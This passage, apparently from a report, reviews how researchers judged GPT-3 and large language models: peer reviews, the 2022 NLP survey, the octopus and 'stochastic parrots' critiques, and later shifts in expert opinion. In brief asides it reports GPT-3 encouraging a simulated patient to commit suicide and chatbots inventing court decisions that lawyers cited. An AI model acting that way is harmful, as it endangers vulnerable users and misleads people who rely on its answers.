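- The first called it one of the most interesting papers of the deep-learning era. This reviewer thought it "unforeseen" that a very large network could perform language tasks without fine-tuning, and recommended the paper for the best-paper award.
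- The second was impressed, but pointed out that GPT-2 had already used the same approach. This reviewer also worried that long articles would leave little room in the prompt for examples.
- The third thought that either these models had achieved a surprisingly high level of reasoning just by processing data, or the field needed better tests. The reviewer also called the work "virtually irreproducible" except by a few large laboratories.
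- The fourth found the improvements "not that surprising", since the model used more data, parameters and computing power. This reviewer complained of a lack of scientific insight and of exaggerated media coverage, but still thought the paper worth accepting.

The fourth reviewer's lack of surprise is weak evidence of foresight, because the reviewer had already seen the results. The reviewer also asked whether performance would keep rising at the same rate if the model were a thousand times larger, so they did not have a confident forecast of what scaling would do.

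NeurIPS (2020), the conference where the paper appeared, named it one of the year's three best papers. A committee of five read the 30 submissions with the highest review scores, shortlisted nine, and ranked them on criteria such as lasting value, rigour and unexpectedness. The committee called the finding that a language model could learn from a few examples "a very surprising result" and thought it likely to stand the test of time.

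This award is hard to reconcile with the claim that academics uniformly dismissed large language models. NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious conferences in AI, and it gave the award two years before ChatGPT. But the conference covers machine learning in general, so the award is weaker evidence about language specialists. The committee's surprise also suggests that its members recognised GPT-3's importance without having expected anything like it.

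### "API science"

Many NLP researchers who were impressed by GPT-3 still didn't want to study it. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that, for a while, colleagues frowned on papers that were mainly about GPT-3, because it was a private product that people had to pay to use. Critics called such work "API science" and pointed out that OpenAI could change or withdraw the model at any time, which would prevent anyone from repeating an experiment. Outsiders also couldn't inspect its parameters. Rogers gave up an idea for another benchmark because testing GPT-3 on it seemed to her like "product testing for free". Michael remembers others replying that researchers had to study the most advanced systems, and these were the ones that existed.

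Researchers also disagreed about whether building larger models was research. Some of those interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said that scaling reliably turned more resources into more useful behaviour, and one called it "super simple" for anyone with the hardware. They therefore gave it low status, as they did the first wave of work on BERT. A minority argued that recent models had gained new abilities, whereas earlier attempts at scaling had brought diminishing returns. They also said that outsiders underestimated how difficult the engineering was.

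A researcher who finds scaling boring because it works so reliably has accepted much of the scaling claim, so low regard for this work doesn't always mean low expectations of it. But these interviews took place after GPT-3, and mostly or entirely after ChatGPT, so scaling probably looked more predictable to the interviewees than it had in 2019.

People in industry were also divided. In BigDATAwire's *Experts Disagree on the Utility of Large Language Models* (2021), the co-founder of an IT-support company said that GPT-3's abilities had surprised him. The chief scientist of a social media analytics company thought that each version of GPT had brought smaller gains and that the models were "hitting a wall".

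### Stanford's workshop and its report

Researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met on 14 October 2020 to discuss GPT-3. The published summary, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, quotes participants without naming them, so readers can't tell which remarks came from OpenAI staff. Two of its four authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

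One participant said that the way the models' abilities grew with size felt like "a law of physics or thermodynamics". Another called GPT-3 "completely alien" and said it was the first system where it wasn't silly to ask whether it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn and understand anything a person can. Others said that to understand language, a system must have intentions, or grasp cause and effect, or at least avoid bad mistakes on rare but important inputs. Some thought it hardly mattered whether a system understood language, because it could perform well without understanding. Their example was a man who had recently won the French Scrabble championship without speaking French.

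Lynch (2021), in *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*, a short account on Stanford's website, reports that participants agreed that GPT-3 was edging closer to general intelligence. The longer summary records no such agreement, only the one remark about AGI, so Lynch's account may not reflect the opinion of everyone present.

Some participants thought the developers of such models might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. It took slightly longer. The Chinese company Huawei described a model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released one slightly larger than GPT-3 that August. Participants also wanted universities to have much more computing power, so that academics could study the models properly.

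In August 2021 more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The term is close to "general-purpose pattern learner" as used in this report, and it covered image models as well as BERT and GPT-3. They argued that AI was coming to depend on a small number of such models, so a defect in one could spread to everything built on it. They also thought that nobody clearly understood how the models worked, when they would fail or what they could do.

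Some colleagues thought the name gave the models too much credit. At a Stanford workshop that month, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called the models castles in the air. Still, a large group at a leading university had publicly described the shift to general-purpose models fifteen months before ChatGPT. The shift had already begun, so describing it took less foresight than predicting it in 2017 would have.

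### Did researchers understate what the models could do?

In October 2021, Bowman accused his own field of making the models look worse than they were. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), he conceded that hype was a real problem but argued that underclaiming was too. His main complaint was that researchers used the failures of old systems as evidence about new ones.

His clearest example is a 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting text to passages and tested question-answering systems on them. On the harder of two versions, the best system's score fell from 81 to 39. That system predated BERT and had learned the task from scratch. BERT later scored 64 on the same test, and in 2019 XLNet scored 69, roughly halving the original shortfall from a perfect score. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning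 systems".

Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 NLP conference that analyzed pretrained models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and the publication of the analysis was almost three years. The sample was small, and the delay was about two years at a conference later in 2021. But a reader who relied on this literature could easily have compared the latest models' successes with BERT's weaknesses.

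Research on newer models lagged partly because good analysis takes time and nobody could examine GPT-3 as closely as BERT. But these reasons don't explain all of the delay, since some newer models were free to download and worked almost exactly like BERT. One of them, DeBERTa, got 96% of the Winograd schemas right on a test where BERT did slightly worse than chance. Adding DeBERTa to a study of BERT would sometimes have reversed the study's conclusion.

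The paper supports part of Bowman's later account of himself. In it, he wrote that falling computing costs would lead to larger and better models even if new ideas ran out. But he expected the resulting upheavals in education, medicine and law to come over "many years or decades". ChatGPT was released thirteen months later, and students were soon using it to write essays.

### Taking sides

By this time the argument had become personal, and researchers took sides over two papers critical of language models. One, from 2020, used a thought experiment about an octopus, and the other, from 2021, compared the models to parrots. McCoy told Quanta Magazine that the question was whether people were "pro- or anti-LLM" (large language model). Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India agreed with some of the 2021 paper but disliked how the whole community organised itself around it, and she left Twitter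 because of the stress. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate at Princeton, found the researchers she admired on opposite sides and didn't know which to join.

Michael and Bowman belonged to a group of eleven researchers who ran a survey to measure these disagreements. Neither was neutral, since Michael had written a long rebuttal of the octopus paper and Bowman had complained of underclaiming. The results were less favourable to large models than one might expect from organisers with these views, which makes it harder to suspect them of slanting the survey in the models' favour.

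### The NLP Community Metasurvey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a survey conducted in May and June 2022. The survey targeted active researchers, defined as people with at least two publications in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's leading society. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 met this definition. The published results cover these 327, roughly 5% of the about 6,300 active researchers worldwide.

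For each statement, respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. They then predicted what percentage of the target group would agree or weakly agree, which is why the organisers called the survey a metasurvey. The statement about scaling was that, given as much computing power and data as could become available this century, larger versions of methods already in use would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP".

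The table shows the results for this statement and several others. The percentages exclude people who called a statement ill-posed, felt they didn't know enough, or preferred not to answer.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 12 to 19 points too low |
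| Some important problems will require strong inductive biases (built-in assumptions) designed by experts | 51% | 12 to 19 points too low |
| Some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | Close to the result |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | About 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |

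"Linguistic structure" here means things like diagrams of a sentence's grammar or lists of the different senses of a word.

The statement about scaling had the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement. Respondents also wrongly expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular answer to a question about where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most popular answer, chosen by 33%, was better problem formulation and task design. Michael and colleagues concluded that public discussion had made belief in scaling look much more common than it was. The gap may be partly an artefact, because respondents predicted in ranges of 20 percentage points and people who have no idea tend to choose the middle range. That could explain a prediction near 50%, but it doesn't affect the finding that only 17% agreed with the statement.

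### Who answered, and who didn't

The respondents were not a random sample. The United States was overrepresented (58% of respondents, compared with 35% of ACL members), and Asia and the Pacific were underrepresented (8%, compared with 26%). Almost three quarters of respondents worked or studied at universities. Students made up a smaller share of respondents than of ACL members, though they may also be less common among people with two recent publications. Many respondents found the survey through Twitter, where much of the argument took place, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

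Some of these imbalances probably affected the results. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe, so the overall figure of 51% might well have been lower in a sample with fewer Americans. Men agreed more often than women (58% to 37%), but the proportion of men was roughly the same as at an earlier ACL conference. In industry, where most of the largest models came from, 58% thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 82% in academia. Support for scaling might therefore have been higher in a survey with more people from industry.

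If the 327 respondents had been a random sample, chance could easily have shifted the 17% by about four percentage points and the results near 50% by about five. The near-even splits on linguistic structure and understanding are therefore effectively ties. Chance can't explain a figure as low as 17%, but nobody knows how much the 95% who didn't answer differed from those who did. This also complicates the comparison with the predicted 47%, because respondents were predicting the views of the whole target group, while the survey measured only those of the people who took part.

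### Rejecting the scaling statement without dismissing the models

The scaling statement was so strong that respondents should have disagreed even if they expected larger models to solve nearly every important problem, or expected enormous progress that depended on one new training technique. The organisers' label, "Scaling solves practically any important problem", is weaker than the statement because it moves "practically" from "solve" to "any". Respondents saw only the full statement, so people who know only the label may misunderstand what 83% of respondents rejected.

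The other answers show that many who rejected it took the models seriously:

1. 57% thought that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI. Even if everyone who accepted the scaling statement was among them, about 40% of respondents must have rejected that statement and still seen significant steps.
2. 83% rejected the scaling statement, but only 50% thought linguistic structure would be necessary. So at least a third rejected scaling alone without wanting a return to linguistic theory. Some of them may have hoped for better learning methods.

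These figures are approximate, because a slightly different group of people declined to take a side on each statement. The first figure also covers more than language models, since the AGI statement mentioned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

The complaint about too much focus on scale is about priorities, so people could make it and still expect scaling to succeed. Respondents who agreed with it were also more likely to worry about the influence of private firms and the carbon footprint of training. Most respondents (82%) expected the most widely cited papers of the next ten years to come from industry, which suggests that many did not consider industry's large models a dead end.

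Respondents also didn't divide neatly into two camps. Michael and colleagues looked for groups of opinions that tended to go together. The largest group concerned large models and accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in the answers. The "civil war" that people remember may describe Twitter better than the field. Dugan, who took the survey on his phone at that year's ACL conference, remembers seeing a "completely crazy side" that expected scaling to lead to general intelligence, and brushing it off. He also remembers the organisers giving out much of the survey there, although only 3% of respondents said they had heard of it through an advertisement at the conference.

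The scaling statement has a deadline of 2100, so it can't be scored yet. Nobody asked respondents what language models would be able to do within a year or two, though other surveys did ask AI researchers to predict when AI would reach specific achievements. We therefore can't tell from the results how many NLP researchers expected something like ChatGPT. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, attended a major NLP conference the week after ChatGPT's release and told Quanta Magazine that people there were asking whether the conference would be the last one.

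## What were the main arguments for dismissing large language models, and how have they fared?

The critics were mostly right about the models of their day, but their specific predictions about what such models could never do have tended to fail. In 2020 two linguists argued that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", and GPT-3 could already do sums like this when their paper appeared. Complaints about reliability have held up much better, since language models still produce confident-sounding falsehoods. Whether predicting text can lead to understanding or to human-level intelligence remains disputed. The successes of the leading systems of 2025 and 2026 don't prove that scaling text prediction was enough, because their makers also train them with rewards and connect them to tools such as search engines.

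### The octopus test

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that she kept having the same argument on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand. Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany, suggested settling it with a peer-reviewed paper. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to achieve with it, which involves something outside language. Their argument has four steps:

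1. To understand an expression is to work out the speaker's intention from it.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation between two things from examples of only one of them.
4. A system trained only on form therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it sees.

They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

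Bender and Koller thought the octopus could manage small talk. If A sent instructions for a coconut catapult and asked for improvements, it could only repeat something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" If a bear then chased A, who had only some sticks and begged for help making a weapon, the octopus would be unable to help, because it had never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything.

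In two further thought experiments about missing data, Bender and Koller argued that a model trained on every Java program on the code-sharing site GitHub, but given no examples of them running, couldn't predict a program's output, and that a model trained on English text and unrelated photographs couldn't count the jumping dogs in a picture. They also cited research on children, who learn words by attending to the same things as the adults around them. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it.

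This is an argument against the text claim, and it resembles Bar-Hillel's older complaint that a translation program lacks a reader's knowledge of the world. It is vague as a forecast, because Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" but didn't say which one.

They were more specific in an appendix, where they tried two prompts on a version of GPT-2 with about half the parameters of the full model. The first was a request for help from someone facing a bear with only sticks. GPT-2's output included punching the bear and running to the store, and placing the sticks over one's head. The second was "Three plus five equals", which GPT-2 completed five times, with seven, six, ten, five and, in one case, no number. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM" (language model).

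Bender and Koller presented their one checkable prediction about pure language models at a conference in July 2020, but results published that May had already contradicted it. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense, added two-digit numbers correctly every time, and three-digit numbers about 80% of the time, after seeing a few examples in the prompt. They also searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model can't have simply memorised most of the answers.

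### Michael's reply

The longest reply was *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) by Julian Michael, who later helped run the 2022 survey of NLP researchers. He told Quanta Magazine that the essay was a polite "takedown" and that Bender had read a draft and corrected some of his misunderstandings. In the essay, he reports that Gwern had tried the same prompts on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about the bear. Michael didn't think this refuted Bender and Koller, because GPT-3 had probably seen official advice on bears and a conversation partner who needs careful coaxing isn't much help in an emergency.

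His first objection was that their tests were unfair. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, which aren't always true or helpful. In one study, BERT filled the gap in "A robin is not a ___" with "robin" and "bird". These errors may reflect the training text, because people rarely write down obvious facts, and "pigs fly" may well be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". A model could therefore have information that its continuations don't reveal.

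He also argued that form contains more than it seems to. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to dull, without knowing what any of these words refers to. It then comes ashore, and A shows it one light thing, one dark thing and so on. It can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael concluded that it must have learned part of the word's meaning underwater. On this view, a learner needs some contact with the world, but perhaps very little.

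The same applies to the Java example. Programmers publish tests alongside their programs, such as `assertEquals(f(3), 9)`, which checks that the function f turns 3 into 9. A model that predicts the text after the comma has to work out f(3). Bender and Koller had conceded that such tests give some information about what programs do, but thought people would have to equip the model to recognise them. Michael pointed out that the model encounters these tests anyway in predicting the next token.

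Later experiments support him on both points. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick reported in 2022 that the largest GPT-3, given a few examples matching colour words to colour codes or direction words to positions on a grid, could often match other such words correctly. Smaller models mostly couldn't. In 2024 researchers at Meta and MIT tested GPT-4 on 800 short programs in Python, another programming language. When it reasoned step by step, it correctly predicted the output of 81% of them. The test differs from Bender and Koller's experiment because GPT-4's training text included explanations of code as well as code.

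### What remains of the octopus

If the octopus test is a test of behaviour, models have now passed fairly demanding versions of it. In a 2025 study at the University of California, San Diego, participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then tried to identify the human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular personality, participants chose it as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is much shorter than the indefinite deception Bender and Koller described, but longer than small talk requires.

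Bender wrote during the 2020 conference that the thought experiment was meant to show what the octopus's input lacked, not whether the octopus could fool A. On that reading, no performance could count against the argument. Bender and Koller reasoned the same way about translation. They admitted that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if models trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as other systems. But they said this result might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

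Michael recalled a similar answer from 2015. Someone had asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, what it would mean if a statistical system passed, and she replied that the challenge then wouldn't be the test they had thought it was. Michael considered such caution sensible, but warned that someone who always reasons this way can't learn from any evidence.

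Bender and Koller's definition of meaning still matters in practice. Michael agreed with them that nothing in the training marks a statement as true, and the lack of such a marker helps explain why language models state falsehoods so fluently. Their argument no longer applies directly to most leading models, because these learn from pictures and people's ratings as well as text.

### "Stochastic Parrots"

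The best-known criticism of large language models began when Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google, asked Bender for papers on the disadvantages of ever larger models. She asked because colleagues kept saying that Google's models had to be bigger than OpenAI's. She and Bender then wrote a paper on the subject together. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper. She maintains that the company fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"*, correctly expected this controversy to make the paper very widely read.

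Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, were mainly concerned with whether anyone should build larger models. They accepted that transformers had kept improving with size, and expected models to keep growing for as long as this continued. They therefore didn't predict that scaling would fail. Most of their argument concerns costs and harms:

- **Energy and money.** Training large models uses a lot of electricity, and the people most exposed to climate change benefit least. One estimate they cited put the emissions from designing and training a single translation model at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.
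- **Training data.** A huge collection of web text isn't a fair sample of what people think. GPT-2's text came from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users in 2016 were men. Filtering can make this worse. One dataset left out every page with a word from a list of about 400, which removed pornography but also some writing by gay and transgender people.
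- **Harm to readers.** People readily find meaning in fluent text, so they may trust or be hurt by statements for which nobody is responsible.

Some of their statements can be checked:

| Claim in 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| People could use models to write students' term papers | Correct; this became common within months of ChatGPT's release |
| Users could get models to reveal private information from their training text | Correct; in 2023 researchers extracted thousands of memorised passages from ChatGPT, including personal details |
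| Companies probably couldn't afford to retrain large models often enough to keep up with changes in language and society | Mostly wrong; the main companies release new models several times a year, and chatbots can search the web |
| Larger datasets won't by themselves remove bias | Holds up; a 2024 study in *Nature* found that models, including GPT-4, linked African American English with less prestigious jobs |

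The estimate of 284 tonnes was far too high, mostly because it was based on a misunderstanding of how the search worked. Google researchers calculated later in 2021 that the true figure was about 3 tonnes. But the general concern about energy looks stronger now. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that their consumption would roughly double by 2030, with AI as the main cause. Many of the harms on the list have little to do with a model's size. A small model trained on the same text, for example, would learn many of the same prejudices.

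The claim about understanding takes up much less of the paper. Bender and colleagues repeated the argument from the octopus paper and described a language model as something that stitches together pieces of language by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They also wrote that "no actual language understanding" takes place when models do well on tests of it. As evidence they cited experiments in which BERT's scores dropped to chance or lower once researchers removed misleading clues from the questions. Those results couldn't show what larger models would do, and Bowman made the same complaint about much of the field.

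Bender and colleagues came closest to forecasting capabilities when they asked whether the models' success on language tests had taught researchers anything about building machines that understand, or had led the field "down the garden path". The approach has since produced useful systems for translation, programming and answering questions, but this isn't progress toward understanding as Bender and colleagues defined it.

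"Stochastic parrot" has since become shorthand for the view that language models only repeat their training text. That is a stronger claim than the original one, because a system can combine words in new ways without understanding them. A model solving a new mathematical problem is evidence against mere repetition, but not against the original worries about cost, bias and accountability.

### Marcus and Davis's test prompts

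Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, another designer of the Winograd Schema Challenge, argued that language models lack a reliable picture of how the world works. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), an article for *MIT Technology Review*, gave examples. In one, a very thirsty person with a cold has added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and can't smell it. GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person drinks it and is now dead. In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half to remove it.

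Marcus and Davis published all their results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which lists 157 tests from August 2020. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests because OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3. He ran most of them twice, once with GPT-3 set to always produce the most probable continuation and once with some randomness.

Marcus and Davis acknowledged that their tests were not a representative sample. They had designed the tests to be hard and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3. They then dropped the ones it answered sensibly, without recording how many. The tests therefore show that GPT-3 made absurd mistakes, but not how often. Gwern argued that critics of this kind can always find some way in which a new method fails, and that what matters is whether it can be made to work.

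Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, replied that these were really mistakes about language that happened to produce false statements, and suggested giving GPT-3 ten times as much data. This was an early version of the blogger Scott Alexander's 2022 prediction that each new model would get right most of the examples critics had used against the previous one.

*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), posted on a statistics blog in March, makes one such comparison. It describes how GPT-3 had earlier invented elaborate explanations for meaningless correlations, such as one between Donald Trump's tweets and the North Korean economy, but now gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation. This change raised the suspicion that OpenAI's staff were correcting answers by hand.

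A less sinister explanation is that in January 2022 OpenAI had switched its customers to versions of GPT-3 with the kind of further training it later used for ChatGPT. That training improved answers in general, including to questions nobody had asked before, but it also means that the better answers weren't a result of scale. And since Marcus and Davis had put their prompts online, later models might have learned from discussions of those prompts.

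Alexander has been broadly right about particular examples, and current models handle the juice and the table easily. Marcus replied at the time that new failures would be just as easy to find. He has also been right, although the failures now tend to occur on much harder or stranger questions.

### Was deep learning hitting a wall?

In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. He argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities that might stop holding, and that they describe how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them. He thought returns from scaling might already be diminishing, and recommended combining neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI.

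If Marcus's title was a prediction about the near future, it was wrong. Within a month of the essay, OpenAI and Google presented much better systems for generating images and text. ChatGPT came out that November, and GPT-4 followed a year after the essay. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam, compared with 213 for GPT-3.5.

He had a better case two and a half years later. In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the largest new models were improving less than their makers had hoped. Even Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. By then, however, companies had found another way to use computing power. They trained models with rewards to reason at length before answering, and these "reasoning models" made rapid progress on exactly the kind of problem that Marcus had thought hard for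 neural networks:

- **Mathematics.** The two systems that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The problems were new, so the systems can't have memorised the solutions.
- **Programming.** In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main programming contest for university students. The best human team solved 11.
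- **Novel puzzles.** ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles with coloured grids, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then at Google, designed it in 2019 to defeat memorisation. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, in 2024, about 5%. OpenAI's o3 reached 76% that December, or 88% with far more computing power, and a model released a year later passed 90%. Scores on a harder second version started in single figures and then also rose quickly.

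Models still make surprising mistakes, and some problems have been hard to fix. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3, without web access, gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about public figures, about twice the rate of its predecessor. Later that year, 22 public broadcasters checked more than 3,000 of popular AI assistants' answers to questions about the news and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

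In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. The models did well with a few discs but failed almost completely at around ten, even when the researchers gave them the procedure. Marcus asked whether this was a "knockout blow". Critics replied that the longest solutions wouldn't fit within the models' output limits, and that some versions of another puzzle in the study had no solution. These objections weaken the study, but they don't explain why the models failed on solutions short enough to fit.

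Marcus made his most useful forecast in May 2022, when he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there would be no artificial general intelligence by the end of 2029. He named five tests, including working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if a system passed three. He didn't accept, but the terms are clear enough for anyone to judge the outcome. Machines have come much closer to passing the code and proof tests than the cooking test.

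### LeCun's aeroplanes and the Moon

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, has spent his career on neural networks and objected to GPT-3 for different reasons. According to The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020), he wrote that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the Moon. The planes might break altitude records, but reaching the Moon would take "a completely different approach". He also said that GPT-3 was "not very good" at answering questions or holding a conversation, and that other approaches did better.

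His evidence was a study by Nabla, a medical technology company that two of his former colleagues co-founded. GPT-3 was somewhat useful for booking appointments, though it once overlooked a patient's 6 p.m. deadline. It made basic mistakes in diagnosis and encouraged a simulated patient to commit suicide. Nabla concluded that GPT-3 was "nowhere near" ready to help much in healthcare.

This was accurate about GPT-3, and OpenAI had warned against using it for medicine, but it held up poorly as a judgement about the method. ChatGPT, a language model with further training, was the most successful conversational program ever made. Language models' medical knowledge also improved quickly, though that doesn't guarantee safe use. In a 2025 University of Oxford study, language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of written medical cases. When members of the public used the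 same models to assess the same cases, they identified one less than 35% of the time, no better than people without the models.

LeCun agreed that machines should learn mainly from unlabelled data. He had compared this kind of learning to a cake, with labelled examples as the icing and rewards as the cherry on top, and Gwern wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 showed the cake layers "finally rising". But LeCun thinks text is the wrong data to learn from. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models have from text, and he argues that most of what people know about the physical world is never written down.

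In January 2022, LeCun turned this into a testable prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, models trained on text were answering such questions correctly. Whether they learned the answer from sentences that state it or inferred it from many indirect ones, text contained more about the physical world than LeCun had thought.

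He added a mathematical argument in 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens before they answer, and correct mistakes along the way. They can solve olympiad problems, which would be very unlikely if the formula described them.

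It is harder to say whether today's systems count as the "completely different approach" that LeCun called for. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published unusually clear evidence in January 2025. Its pretrained language model solved 15.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. After further training that rewarded correct answers to problems a program could check, the model solved 71%. Pretraining alone was therefore far from enough for the model to do well in a single attempt.

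However, researchers at Tsinghua University found later that year that pretrained models often solved as many problems as their reward-trained versions, or more, when both could try each problem hundreds of times. This suggests that the rewards mostly make a model use abilities it already has. If so, the text claim is fairly well supported, since predicting text supplied the abilities, but the strong version of the scaling claim is not, because reward training rather than a larger model made them dependable.

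### Pinker and Aaronson on scaling

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated these issues on Aaronson's blog in the summer of 2022, just after Aaronson had agreed to spend a year at OpenAI. Pinker distinguished two questions that critics often confused: whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does, and whether making such models larger is a good way to build better AI. The questions are separate because a machine can do a job well without working like a person.

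His arguments on the first question were strong and still hold. GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training text, which he estimated to be 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak quite well after three years. Babies' early speech also doesn't resemble the output of a half-trained language model.

Pinker was more doubtful than confident about the second. He considered "general intelligence" meaningless, because what counts as intelligent depends on the goal and the situation. Aaronson replied that he could easily imagine an intelligence far beyond ours, such as a simulation of Albert Einstein that ran a thousand times faster. Pinker admitted that GPT-3 had disproved his intuitions about what a large network trained on so much text could do. But he doubted Alexander's prediction that each new model would avoid the blunders of the last, since he thought more data could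 at best make up for the lack of a model of the world.

Pinker also remarked that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, except to show off what it could do. Within a year people were using ChatGPT for all three. In 2023 two New York lawyers were fined after submitting a brief that cited fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT, and by the end of 2025 a public database listed more than 500 similar cases worldwide. Pinker had underestimated how useful the models would become, although these lawyers relied on them too much.

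### Who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton had never dismissed learning from text. In 2020 he joked, in a remark that Gwern quotes, that GPT-3's performance suggested the answer to life, the universe and everything was "just 4.398 trillion parameters". (This is 2 to the power of 42, and 42 is the answer in Douglas Adams's novel.) But he did change his estimate of how soon machines might become more intelligent than people. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more. His reasons were that models such as GPT-4 seemed to hold far more knowledge than any person, with far fewer connections than a brain has, and that identical copies of a model can share whatever each learns.

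Yoshua Bengio, whose group built the early neural language model of 2003, had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer. He changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT came out, impressed by how well the new models handled language. In 2023 he thought 5 to 20 years was likely, and he began to work mainly on the risks of AI.

Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind most dramatically, because he had been a sceptic for much longer. In June 2022 he described in *The Economist* how GPT-3 had given serious answers to absurd questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time. About a year later he said in an interview that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that machines with anything like human intelligence were perhaps hundreds of years away, and he found the speed of progress terrifying. But he still criticised some of what the models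 produced, and in July 2023 he published a scathing account of an essay that GPT-4 had written in his style.

None of the three had a new theory of why the models worked. They changed their minds because they saw what the models could do, which is a good reason but gives them no special authority about what will happen next. They are also famous partly because their reversals were striking, and nobody has counted how many experts became more sceptical in the same years.

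Bender, LeCun and Marcus have mostly kept their positions. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call "artificial intelligence" a marketing term and describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company to build systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. He says language models are useful but a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

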